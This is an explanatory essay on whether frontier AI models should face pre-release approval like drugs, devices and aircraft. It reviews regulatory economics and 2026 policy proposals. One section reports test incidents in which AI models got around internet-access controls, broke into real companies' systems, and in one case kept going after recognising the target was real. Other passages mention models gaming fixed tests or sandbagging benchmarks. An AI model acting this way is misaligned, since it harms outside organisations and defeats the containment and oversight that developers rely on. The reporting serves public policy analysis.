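In September 1960 an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, particularly after British doctors reported nerve damage in patients. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects.

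More than 10,000 children harmed by thalidomide were born worldwide, but only 17 in the United States. Some of those 17 were harmed because the company had already sent samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. This is unusually clear evidence for approval before sale, because other countries allowed the same drug to be sold in the same years. But Kelsey did not know that the drug harmed unborn children, and her delay protected Americans partly because the harm was discovered elsewhere first.

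The scandal led Congress to pass the 1962 drug amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and they had to wait for FDA approval before selling it. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the older law, which already covered safety. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence for requiring proof that a drug works, the part of the 1962 law that critics have attacked most.

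### Fewer new drugs, and later ones

Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 amendments in 1973. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, fitted it to the years before 1962 and concluded that the law accounted for the whole decline. He also found little evidence that the law had kept useless drugs off the market. He estimated that it harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

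Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. But Britain also began reviewing the safety of new drugs in the 1960s, so it is an imperfect comparison.

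There is also strong evidence that many of the older drugs did not work. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review products it had approved on safety grounds alone. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. A fall in the number of new drugs is a smaller loss if nearly a third of the old ones were ineffective.

Critics also complained about delay. The pharmacologist William Wardell (1973) introduced the term "drug lag" after comparing Britain and the United States over the decade to 1971. Of the new drugs he studied, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in America. The drugs missing from America included beta blockers, which treat heart disease. But the lag sometimes protected Americans. British doctors prescribed practolol, a beta blocker, for several years before discovering that it could damage patients' eyes.

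The lag has since largely disappeared. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet deadlines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA typically took 322 days to review a new drug, compared with 366 for the European agency. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons lost them at most 56,000. The gain came from reading the same evidence faster, so it doesn't support demanding less evidence. Deadlines may also carry a risk. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data.

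Faster reviews have not made drugs cheap to develop. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) used confidential data from ten companies and estimated an average cost of $2.6 billion for each approved drug, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) used public accounts for 63 drugs and found a median of $985 million. A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND put the median at $708 million and the average at $1.3 billion. The average was higher because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Hinton's figure of around a billion dollars is therefore reasonable. DiMasi's team also found that a drug takes about eight years from its first human trial to approval, and that only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials is approved.

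These totals include more than the cost of regulation. Without a regulator, a company would still have to find out which of its drugs worked, and it would probably run some trials to persuade doctors and insurers. None of the three estimates shows how much less it would spend.

### Vioxx

In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. A trial of about 8,000 patients the next year found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must protect the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning on its own, and the two sides took until April 2002 to agree on one. In September 2004 another trial found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a dummy pill, and Merck withdrew it.

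About 20 million Americans had taken the drug by then. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. They multiplied the risks seen in studies by the number of prescriptions, so the true figure could be quite different. The trials before approval were too small and too short to settle whether the drug caused heart disease, and the FDA was slow to act on later evidence. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to order new warnings and further studies after approval.

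### The two errors

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake: approving a harmful or useless product, or refusing or delaying a good one. Vioxx is an example of the first, and the late arrival of beta blockers is an example of the second. With the same evidence, it can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common.

Regulators may lean towards rejecting drugs because the public doesn't see the deaths caused by delay. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary by a longtime critic of the FDA, argues that newspapers write about people killed by a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard".

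The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. For example, suppose a regulator must judge 200 new drugs, of which half work and half only cause side effects. A trial gives each drug a score. The useless drugs score 0 on average and the working ones score 3, but scores in both groups vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator approves every drug that scores above some cut-off.

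Now suppose the drugs treat a deadly disease with no other treatment. Refusing a working drug does 10 units of harm, and approving a useless one does 1. For a mild disease, the numbers are reversed.

| Cut-off | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs refused | Total harm, deadly disease | Total harm, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 23.3 | 1.2 | 35 | 234 |
| 1.50 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 74 | 74 |
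| 1.96 (the usual convention) | 2.5 | 14.9 | 152 | 40 |
| 2.27 | 1.2 | 23.3 | 234 | 35 |

The best cut-off is 0.73 for the deadly disease and 2.27 for the mild one. In general it is d/2 + ln(A/R)/d, where d is the gap between the two average scores (here 3), A is the harm from approving a useless drug and R is the harm from refusing a working one. The conventional cut-off does fairly well for the mild disease, but for the deadly one it causes more than four times as much harm as the best cut-off. The best cut-off also depends on the share of candidate drugs that are useless. If nine in ten were, it would rise to about 1.5 for the deadly disease.

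Montazerhodjat and Lo did this with data on real diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They also let the size of the trial vary, since a larger trial gives better evidence but keeps patients waiting longer. They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it causes. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, the side effects of medical treatment 0.07, and prostate cancer 0.05.

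According to a 2015 calculation, the regulator should accept a 27.9% chance of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The conventional threshold is 2.5%. The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. So a single threshold is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the 2015 calculation assumed that half of all candidate drugs work and that side effects are equally bad whatever the disease. It also left out how the threshold might affect which drugs companies choose to develop.

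### What happens when the rules change for some devices

Economists still argue about the effects of the 1962 law because it applied to all new drugs at once. Medical devices offer something closer to a natural experiment, because the FDA sometimes moves one type of device into a less strictly regulated class and leaves similar types where they are. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the types that were moved with those left in place. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the later differences are more likely to have come from the change in rules.

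Twelve types of device, including some soft contact lenses, moved from the strictest class to the middle one. Patents and new products for these devices rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of companies entering the field for the first time rose by 600%, though from a base of about one company per device type every ten years. Rogers found no statistically significant change in serious injuries, but his preferred estimate suggested more hospitalisations.

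When devices moved from the middle class to the lightest one, the increase in patents was smaller and not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices of the medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, and reported hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71%. Rogers thinks lawsuits explain the surprising improvement in safety, because a company that no longer needed FDA clearance could no longer use it as a defence in court. Safety improved most at large companies, which had the most to lose, and did not improve after a 2015 change affecting devices that had already lost this protection.

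Matthew Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, raised a serious problem with the injury data in an earlier version of that paper. The FDA's database began to include hospital reports in 1991 and manufacturer reports in 1996, around the time many of the devices moved to the lightest class, so comparing reports before and after the move could be misleading. Rogers replies that companies face strict enforcement if they fail to report serious injuries, and that a reporting effect should also have appeared after the 2015 change.

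The devices the FDA chose to move were also ones it considered relatively safe. Rogers estimates that moving a device out of the strictest class makes it more dangerous unless it has already been on the market for about 30 years, or 63 years for a move to the lightest class. His results are good evidence that heavy regulation suppresses improvements to familiar products, but he says they do not cover radically new ones.

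In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that between 1977 and 2007 the first medical device in a new category spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the approval process than the next company's device. Earlier researchers had found that going first was an advantage for drugs. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay costs the first device's maker about 7% of the revenue it can expect over the product's lifetime, and smaller companies are less likely to go first. Some of the extra time may be worth it, since reviewers have more to learn about the first device of its kind. Stern suggests that regulators could shorten the delay by publishing guidance sooner.

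### The same device under two regulators

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, come closest to weighing both errors with real data. They studied the 2004–2013 market for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. The FDA required evidence that a stent was effective, usually from large trials, while European reviewers checked only its safety. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier.

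But Europeans knew much less about the stents they were getting. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents approved in America, but for just 20% of those sold only in Europe. When a stent sold in Europe was also going through an American trial, European doctors' use of it became steadier and increased over time, which suggests they were learning from the results. Use of stents without such a trial showed neither pattern. Doctors apparently learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody was systematically recording how patients fared.

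Grennan and Town then used an economic model to estimate the best amount of testing. They could not distinguish American policy from the best one, and they calculated that requiring at least six more months of trials would raise Europe's total benefit by 5 to 8%. If monitoring after sale could teach doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, the gain would be 19%. Their comparison is stronger than Peltzman's because the same products faced two regulators at the same time. However, it covers only one kind of device and does not count stents that nobody invented because testing cost too much.

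Europe has since tightened its rules for medical devices. According to a 2026 review, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the evidence that the resulting delays reduce innovation came largely from companies' own reports until recently. In a newer economic model, delays reduce innovation because a longer assessment uses up part of a device's patent term, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model's inputs.

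Medical devices that use AI have revived the complaint about American delay. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk*, a 2026 opinion article by two Massachusetts doctors, cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Another review found that the FDA had authorised only one of 26 AI products for digital pathology sold in Europe and Britain. A chest X-ray program from the company Harrison.ai can identify 124 findings abroad but has American authorisation for only five. The doctors disclose ties to Harrison.ai, whose petition for an easier route to authorisation the FDA had rejected. Their figures show that American patients have fewer of these products. Establishing whether the missing ones work would take the kind of evidence that Grennan and Town had for stents.

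## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

Approval seems to have been worthwhile for heart stents. Whether it would be for frontier models depends on how far they share the features that make it work for medicines and aircraft.

### Customers, bystanders and a handful of companies

An airline passenger cannot inspect a wing, and a patient cannot tell from taking a pill whether it prevents strokes. Similarly, a company that buys access to a frontier model can try it on its own work but cannot easily find out whether it would help someone build a weapon. The company also has little reason to check, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly be strangers. Customers may leave a developer whose model gives wrong answers, but they are unlikely to leave one over this danger. The case for an outside check is arguably stronger for AI than for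 medicines, where the patient who hopes to benefit also bears most of the risk.

Everyday uses of AI affect bystanders too. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes the organisation that buys a system from the people it uses the system on. An insurer or employer chooses the software, while the patient or job applicant is subject to its decisions and often cannot opt out.

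A regulator also has to be able to find the companies. Carpenter and his Harvard colleague Carson Ezell (2024) suspect that approval rules are only practical in an industry with few firms, and note that the rising cost of training favours a small number of developers. Large training runs also use so much computing power that data centre owners might notice an undisclosed one. But better algorithms keep making a given level of capability cheaper to reach, and small groups can modify models that others have trained.

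Like drug development, AI development has natural points for a check. A regulator could ask for evidence before a large training run, before a company uses a model internally, or before release.

### Making companies produce evidence

AI Now's main lesson from the history of the FDA is that regulation can lead companies to learn more about their products. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the study, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Her argument fits the results of the FDA's review after 1962, which many older drugs failed. AI developers also know less about their products than they could, and they keep much of what they know to themselves.

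Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator with the power to refuse approval usually wants more proof than the company would have wanted for itself, so the company runs more tests. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it has a strong reason to keep the trust of the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers depend on new models in much the same way. By contrast, the AI Now Institute observes that rich technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

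The FDA has much less leverage once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 further studies of those drugs, and five years later they had completed 26.

Approval rules may not have created this knowledge by themselves. Statistics, pharmacology and cancer research advanced in the same decades, and the FDA took much of its system of phased trials from cancer researchers. If good tests have to come before approval rules, an AI approval rule might at first produce a lot of paperwork of doubtful value, as Amodei feared in 2023.

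### What would the regulator approve?

The FDA approves a particular molecule for particular uses, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses. AI Now therefore concludes that the FDA's methods suit finished applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, where a regulator can check whether the readings are correct, better than the models underneath them. For the underlying models, AI Now suggests learning from financial regulators, who try to control risks to the whole banking system.

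Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem because it covers only four dangers. Testers can check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon without knowing why customers bought it. But a hospital could not learn from this approval whether the model gives good medical advice. AI Now wants developers to prove benefits as well as safety, because nobody can weigh harms against unmeasured benefits.

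A second difficulty is that a pill stays the same after approval, while a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and any further training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one cybersecurity test, a model's tendency to break into the surrounding computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Approving a model would therefore mean little unless the regulator also specified its setup.

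Aircraft and medical device regulators have procedures for changes to a product, but these procedures mainly cover changes by the manufacturer. Many companies besides the developer can alter an AI model before it reaches the public. The company that adapts a model for a bank knows how the bank will use it but may know little about how the developer trained it, while the developer may know little about how the bank will use it. The regulator would also have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as new.

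Variation also makes it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. But a report that a model misbehaved with one set of tools may be of little use for predicting how it behaves with another.

### Harms without a track record

Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacle to regulating AI like medicine may be that drug regulators work with large samples and well-understood risks, while AI testers do not. Researchers have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver, so a reviewer knows what to measure and roughly how likely each outcome is. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them, and with AI even the list may be incomplete.

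Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators ran stress tests, which estimate how an institution would cope with bad conditions, but the tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers could also miss a danger that nobody has thought of. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the strictest possible rule is not justified just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

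The FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has no real equivalent for AI, because a model's billions of weights do not divide into parts with known failure rates.

### Attackers and copies

The aircraft calculation also relies on parts failing by chance, whereas attackers search for failures. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every million attempts to get dangerous help. That would be a very good record if people only found the failures by accident. But an attacker who automates a million independent attempts has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). The attacker can then reuse it or publish it, and the safeguards will fail nearly every time someone copies it.

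Aviation relies on passenger screening and locked cockpit doors, rather than reliable parts, to stop hijackers. The equivalents for AI are checking who the customers are and monitoring what they do, both of which have to continue after release.

Whether a developer can do any of this depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. This works better than a car recall, because many owners never take the car in for repair. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot monitor use, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. The older regimes all rely on correcting some mistakes after sale, so a regulator that could not do this would need to be surer that a model is safe before its release.

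### Harm before release

A drug that fails in development usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that an unreleased model is different, because someone could steal the weights and use them. In 2026 several developers disclosed a more direct problem: their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

In July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, a research model it had never planned to release was mainly responsible, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training.

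OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the most recent one stopped. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. In September, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

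Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google said that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May and stopped after determining that they were real (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Google said the incidents caused no damage and did not consider them misalignment.

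Using an outside tester did not prevent these accidents. The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Anthropic and Google and in a separate case that OpenAI disclosed. A government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also had trouble. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test in July. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

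The developers reported limited damage, mainly exposed credentials and some private data. But the incidents show how AI testing differs from drug testing. Volunteers in a drug trial take the same pill that patients will take later, whereas AI testers often remove safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. A model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than when it is on sale.

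The older regimes do have rules for dangerous tests. The FDA must clear a drug trial before it starts, and American pilots must conduct test flights over open water or sparsely populated areas. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for similar rules for AI, with federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose what happens.

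Even rules for testing might start too late. OpenAI's models first gained unapproved internet access in May, during training, weeks before the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Carpenter and Ezell had already asked whether approval should apply to large training runs, to some later modifications, or to running the data centres where developers train and store models.

### Could approval still work?

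Carpenter and Ezell group the conditions for approval under three headings. "Scope" is which models and companies the rule covers. "Observability" is whether tests can reveal the risks and whether the regulator can tell whether companies ran them properly. "Enforceability" is whether developers could avoid the rule by working in secret or abroad.

Their comparison with banking suggests how much effort observability might take. In 2022 American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, and regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures about each bank every quarter. No government watches AI developers nearly as closely. Enforcement abroad also matters more for AI than for medicines, because a harmful drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while the effects of a dangerous model could spread across borders.

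They conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet. They think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they say this is not an "impossibility result". The 1906 drug law let American officials remove products from the market but did not require approval for ordinary drugs, and the modern system took most of a century to develop. Reporting requirements and better tests could similarly prepare the way for AI approval. Countries also need not compete to have the weakest rules. Europe, for example, moved its drug standards towards America's stricter ones.

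The trouble with gradual learning, as they acknowledge, is that people might learn only from a disaster, and some disasters would be hard to recover from. Their paper also predates the incidents of 2026, which have improved the evidence on cyberattacks. Testers can now observe models breaking into real systems and measure how much the safeguards help. For a biological attack, they can safely test only some of the steps.

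### Jet aircraft in 1925

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has used aviation to argue against regulation. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that regulating the leading models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. In the interview, reproduced by Today in the Markets, he called the debate about existential risk premature until researchers had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Verdict reported that he also said nobody in 1930 could have imagined how to make a turbojet safe, yet jets became extremely reliable.

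This comparison is mainly an argument against controlling development. When campaigners proposed a six-month pause in 2023, LeCun said he favoured regulating products that reach people but saw no point in regulating research (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). Someone could accept that view and still support safety tests before release. LeCun later argued against restricting access to AI on security grounds, and in a 2026 speech at the United Nations he compared such limits to restricting the printing press in the 15th century (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

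LeCun still thinks AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs before it reaches the intelligence of animals and humans (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). But a model does not need human-level intelligence to break into a computer system. In the UN speech, he named coding and mathematics as the two areas where current models are smart, and coding is the skill that matters most for cyberattacks. His comparison is more persuasive for loss of control, because the most serious fears there concern systems that do not exist yet.

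The history of aviation also supports him only in part. Congress began to regulate aircraft in 1926, a year after his imaginary date, because propeller planes were already crashing. Officials then could not have written useful standards for jets. Even in 1952, British regulators approved the first jet airliner, the Comet, without understanding how repeated pressurisation would weaken its cabin, and two of the aircraft broke up in flight in 1954. But by then Britain had an authority that could ground the Comet and investigators who could find the cause. This history is a reason to set up a regulator for existing AI models but to avoid writing detailed rules for future ones.

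### Nuclear materials

Amodei considers cars, aircraft and drugs the best comparison only "at the current stage". He thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. Such systems would threaten humanity as a whole, and governments might need stricter measures than he proposes now. He does not want to write those measures yet, for the same reason he opposed binding rules in 2023.

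His comparison implies a very different policy from product approval, in which a regulator certifies that a product is safe before it goes on sale. Governments control who may have plutonium, guard it and keep records of it, which international inspectors check. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to train or even possess the most powerful models, with strict security and inspections. These rules would apply to development even if the developer never planned to release the model.

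Nuclear accounting works because the material is scarce and physical. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can look for a missing quantity of that size. If someone copies a model's weights, the original is still there, so nothing appears to be missing. Advanced chips and data centres are more like plutonium, because inspectors can count them. Restricting AI would also deprive people of more benefits than restricting plutonium does, since the same model that could help an attacker might be useful to millions of others.

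Amodei does not specify what evidence would show that AI had reached this stage. Without an agreed trigger, governments could tighten the rules long before they need to, or wait until a developer has trained a dangerous model.

### What transfers from each regime

The most useful part of American car regulation is the power to act against defects that no written standard covers, which an AI regulator would also need. Fixed public tests are less suited to AI, because a developer could train a model to pass them. An AI regulator could copy Europe's variable test conditions and its ban on designs that cheat, although a cheating program in a car is easier to find than a tendency to cheat in a model's weights. Self-certification is a poor fit for the four harms, because a recall after a catastrophe would come too late.

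Almost all of aviation's system for learning from accidents should transfer to AI. Independent investigators, confidential reports of near misses and a duty to report serious failures within a day depend little on the product. They would have been useful in 2026, when months passed between some of the intrusions and their disclosure. The FAA's practice of examining how engineers developed complex software would transfer only in part, because engineers specify what an aircraft program should do at each step, and nobody does that for a trained model. The numerical limits on failure do not transfer. Delegating checks to the developer's staff would recreate the conflict of interest that contributed to the 737 MAX disaster, even though they know the model best.

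An AI regime could follow medicine by putting the burden of proof on the company, requiring it to hand over unfavourable results and making it get clearance before a dangerous test. It could also have companies release a model to a small group of customers first and then gradually to more, as drug trials do with patients. That would reveal common faults but probably not a rare one that an attacker later finds. Randomised trials can measure how much a model helps novices with a task, but they cannot estimate the odds of a single catastrophe. Approval for a named use suits an AI product for diagnosing cancer much better than the general-purpose model it runs on. Regulators could also withdraw a model's approval, as they can a drug's, but this would not work for open-weight models.

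## What would a safety regime for AI models require?

Legislators who borrow from the older regimes have to decide which developers the rules cover, what those developers must test for, who checks the tests, what counts as passing and who can stop a release. The law must also deal with accidents after release and with a regulator that misuses its power. Several organisations published answers in the summer of 2026.

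On 2 June, OpenAI released a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, the legislative proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay. In July, the head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis, called in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for a standards body funded mostly by the industry. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal scheme in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. An older study, *Certified Safe* (2024), adapted the FAA's type certification to AI models and remains the strictest of the five designs.

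### Which developers the rules would cover

Anthropic's framework applies to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. ARI sets a compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and a much lower money threshold of $100 million a year spent on training.

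Each rule would cover some companies that the other would not. A company that spends $2 billion a year on research and trains its largest model on 3 × 10^25 FLOP would come under Anthropic's rules but not ARI's. A start-up with little revenue that spends $300 million training a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP would come under ARI's but probably not Anthropic's. Both would exempt a small group that modifies somebody else's open-weight model.

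A compute threshold allows ARI's rules to apply from the first day of a training run, because a developer knows roughly how much computation the run will use before starting it. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and neither rule would cover it. Anthropic and ARI both want regular reviews of the thresholds and expect to replace them eventually with measures of capability.

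Hassabis would start by classifying a model as frontier if it scored high enough on a set of capability benchmarks, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can run the benchmarks until the model exists, and a developer might be tempted to hold down the model's scores.

### Which dangers, and which models

Anthropic limits the tests to the four harms in Amodei's essay: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. ARI's longer list includes chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons and large-scale manipulation. The regulator could add dangers to it but not remove any. OpenAI's list resembles Anthropic's, but Khan points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

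Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates each risk and certify every year that it had followed it. Whenever it released a materially more capable model, it would publish a system card describing the model's abilities, behaviour and test results. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report covering all its models together, including the danger remaining after safeguards. A reader of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with access to everything. The developer would also have to protect its model weights from theft and hire people to try to break in.

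The framework is weaker on models that a company uses only internally. It requires system cards only when a model goes on general release. The risk report must include an internal model only if it is "substantially riskier" than the models customers can use, and up to six months could pass before the next report. The framework also doesn't define "deployment" in its section on blocking models. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions development, storage and use, but it is unclear whether a court would decide that this lets the agency act against internal use. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI had never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

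ARI closes the gap by defining deployment to include internal use. Its blueprint also requires confidential quarterly reports on automated AI research, modelled on listed companies' financial reports. A developer would report how much of its computing power goes to AI systems working on their own, and how much of their output a person checks. It would have to report any major change within four business days.

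### Who does the testing

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would still test its own models, but within six months of the law's enactment it would also have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's assessment of each risk and whether the redactions were justified. The developer could protect trade secrets but generally could not prevent criticism. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies currently decide for each release whether to give outsiders access, and under what confidentiality terms.

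The evaluator could not have a financial stake in the developer, but the developer would normally choose and pay the evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues compare such arrangements to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Suppose each evaluator has a one in five chance of mistakenly clearing a dangerous model, independently of the others. A developer assigned an evaluator at random would get the model cleared 20% of the time. If it could consult five evaluators and hire the most favourable, the figure would rise to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If it then also needed approval from a second evaluator chosen by the government, the figure would fall to 13%. In practice a second evaluator would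 help less, because evaluators who use the same tests tend to miss the same dangers.

Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least when the stakes are high. Evaluators could also draw their fees from a common industry fund and observe a waiting period before taking jobs with developers. These are mostly options, whereas ARI would make similar safeguards compulsory. All fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, evaluators would rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The regulator would need to set that cap carefully because the industry is so small. An evaluator with five developers as its only clients, all paying equal fees, would get 20% of its revenue from each and could not meet a lower cap.

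Khan questions whether the United States needs a private market in evaluators. Governments use private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could probably start sooner, would not depend on developers for fees and could work more easily with classified information about weapons. ARI also wants the government to do all the examinations at first, with a standing team for each developer like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks. Private evaluators would join later, and only for risks where the government had certified that there were enough qualified evaluators.

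### Finding the staff

Government testing would depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, or a similar body. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implied a budget of about $100 million a year for the centre. According to Khan, running tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, and hiring experts is harder because developers can pay them far more. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 200 of them, with nothing left for secure computers.

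Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies they would be testing. Khan therefore wants staff to stay out of decisions about former employers and to wait before returning to the industry. A complete ban on former employees would go too far, since it would exclude much of the available expertise. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

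### What counts as passing

Anthropic's framework would let the agency act if the developer or its evaluator found that the models posed a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards. It does not specify how large a significant risk is, and the FAA's failure rates can't readily be used instead. Two careful evaluators who agree about what a model can do could therefore still disagree about whether it passes.

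ARI distinguishes between whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. A company could promise to check for biological risks once every three years and keep that promise without making anyone much safer. According to Khan, the annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint would check only whether a developer follows its framework. ARI wants the government to set minimum standards for every developer's framework and never delegate the judgement of whether a framework meets them.

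ARI's minimum standards could change as the science improved, but never in a way that reduced the public's protection. This rule would prevent developers from weakening their commitments when a competitor pulled ahead. But the rule could also keep needlessly expensive requirements in place, because the regulator might struggle to prove that a cheaper test protects the public just as well.

*Certified Safe* follows aviation more closely. While a model is still training, the regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements for that model and plan an experiment to test each one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list will be hard, as will designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets the requirements.

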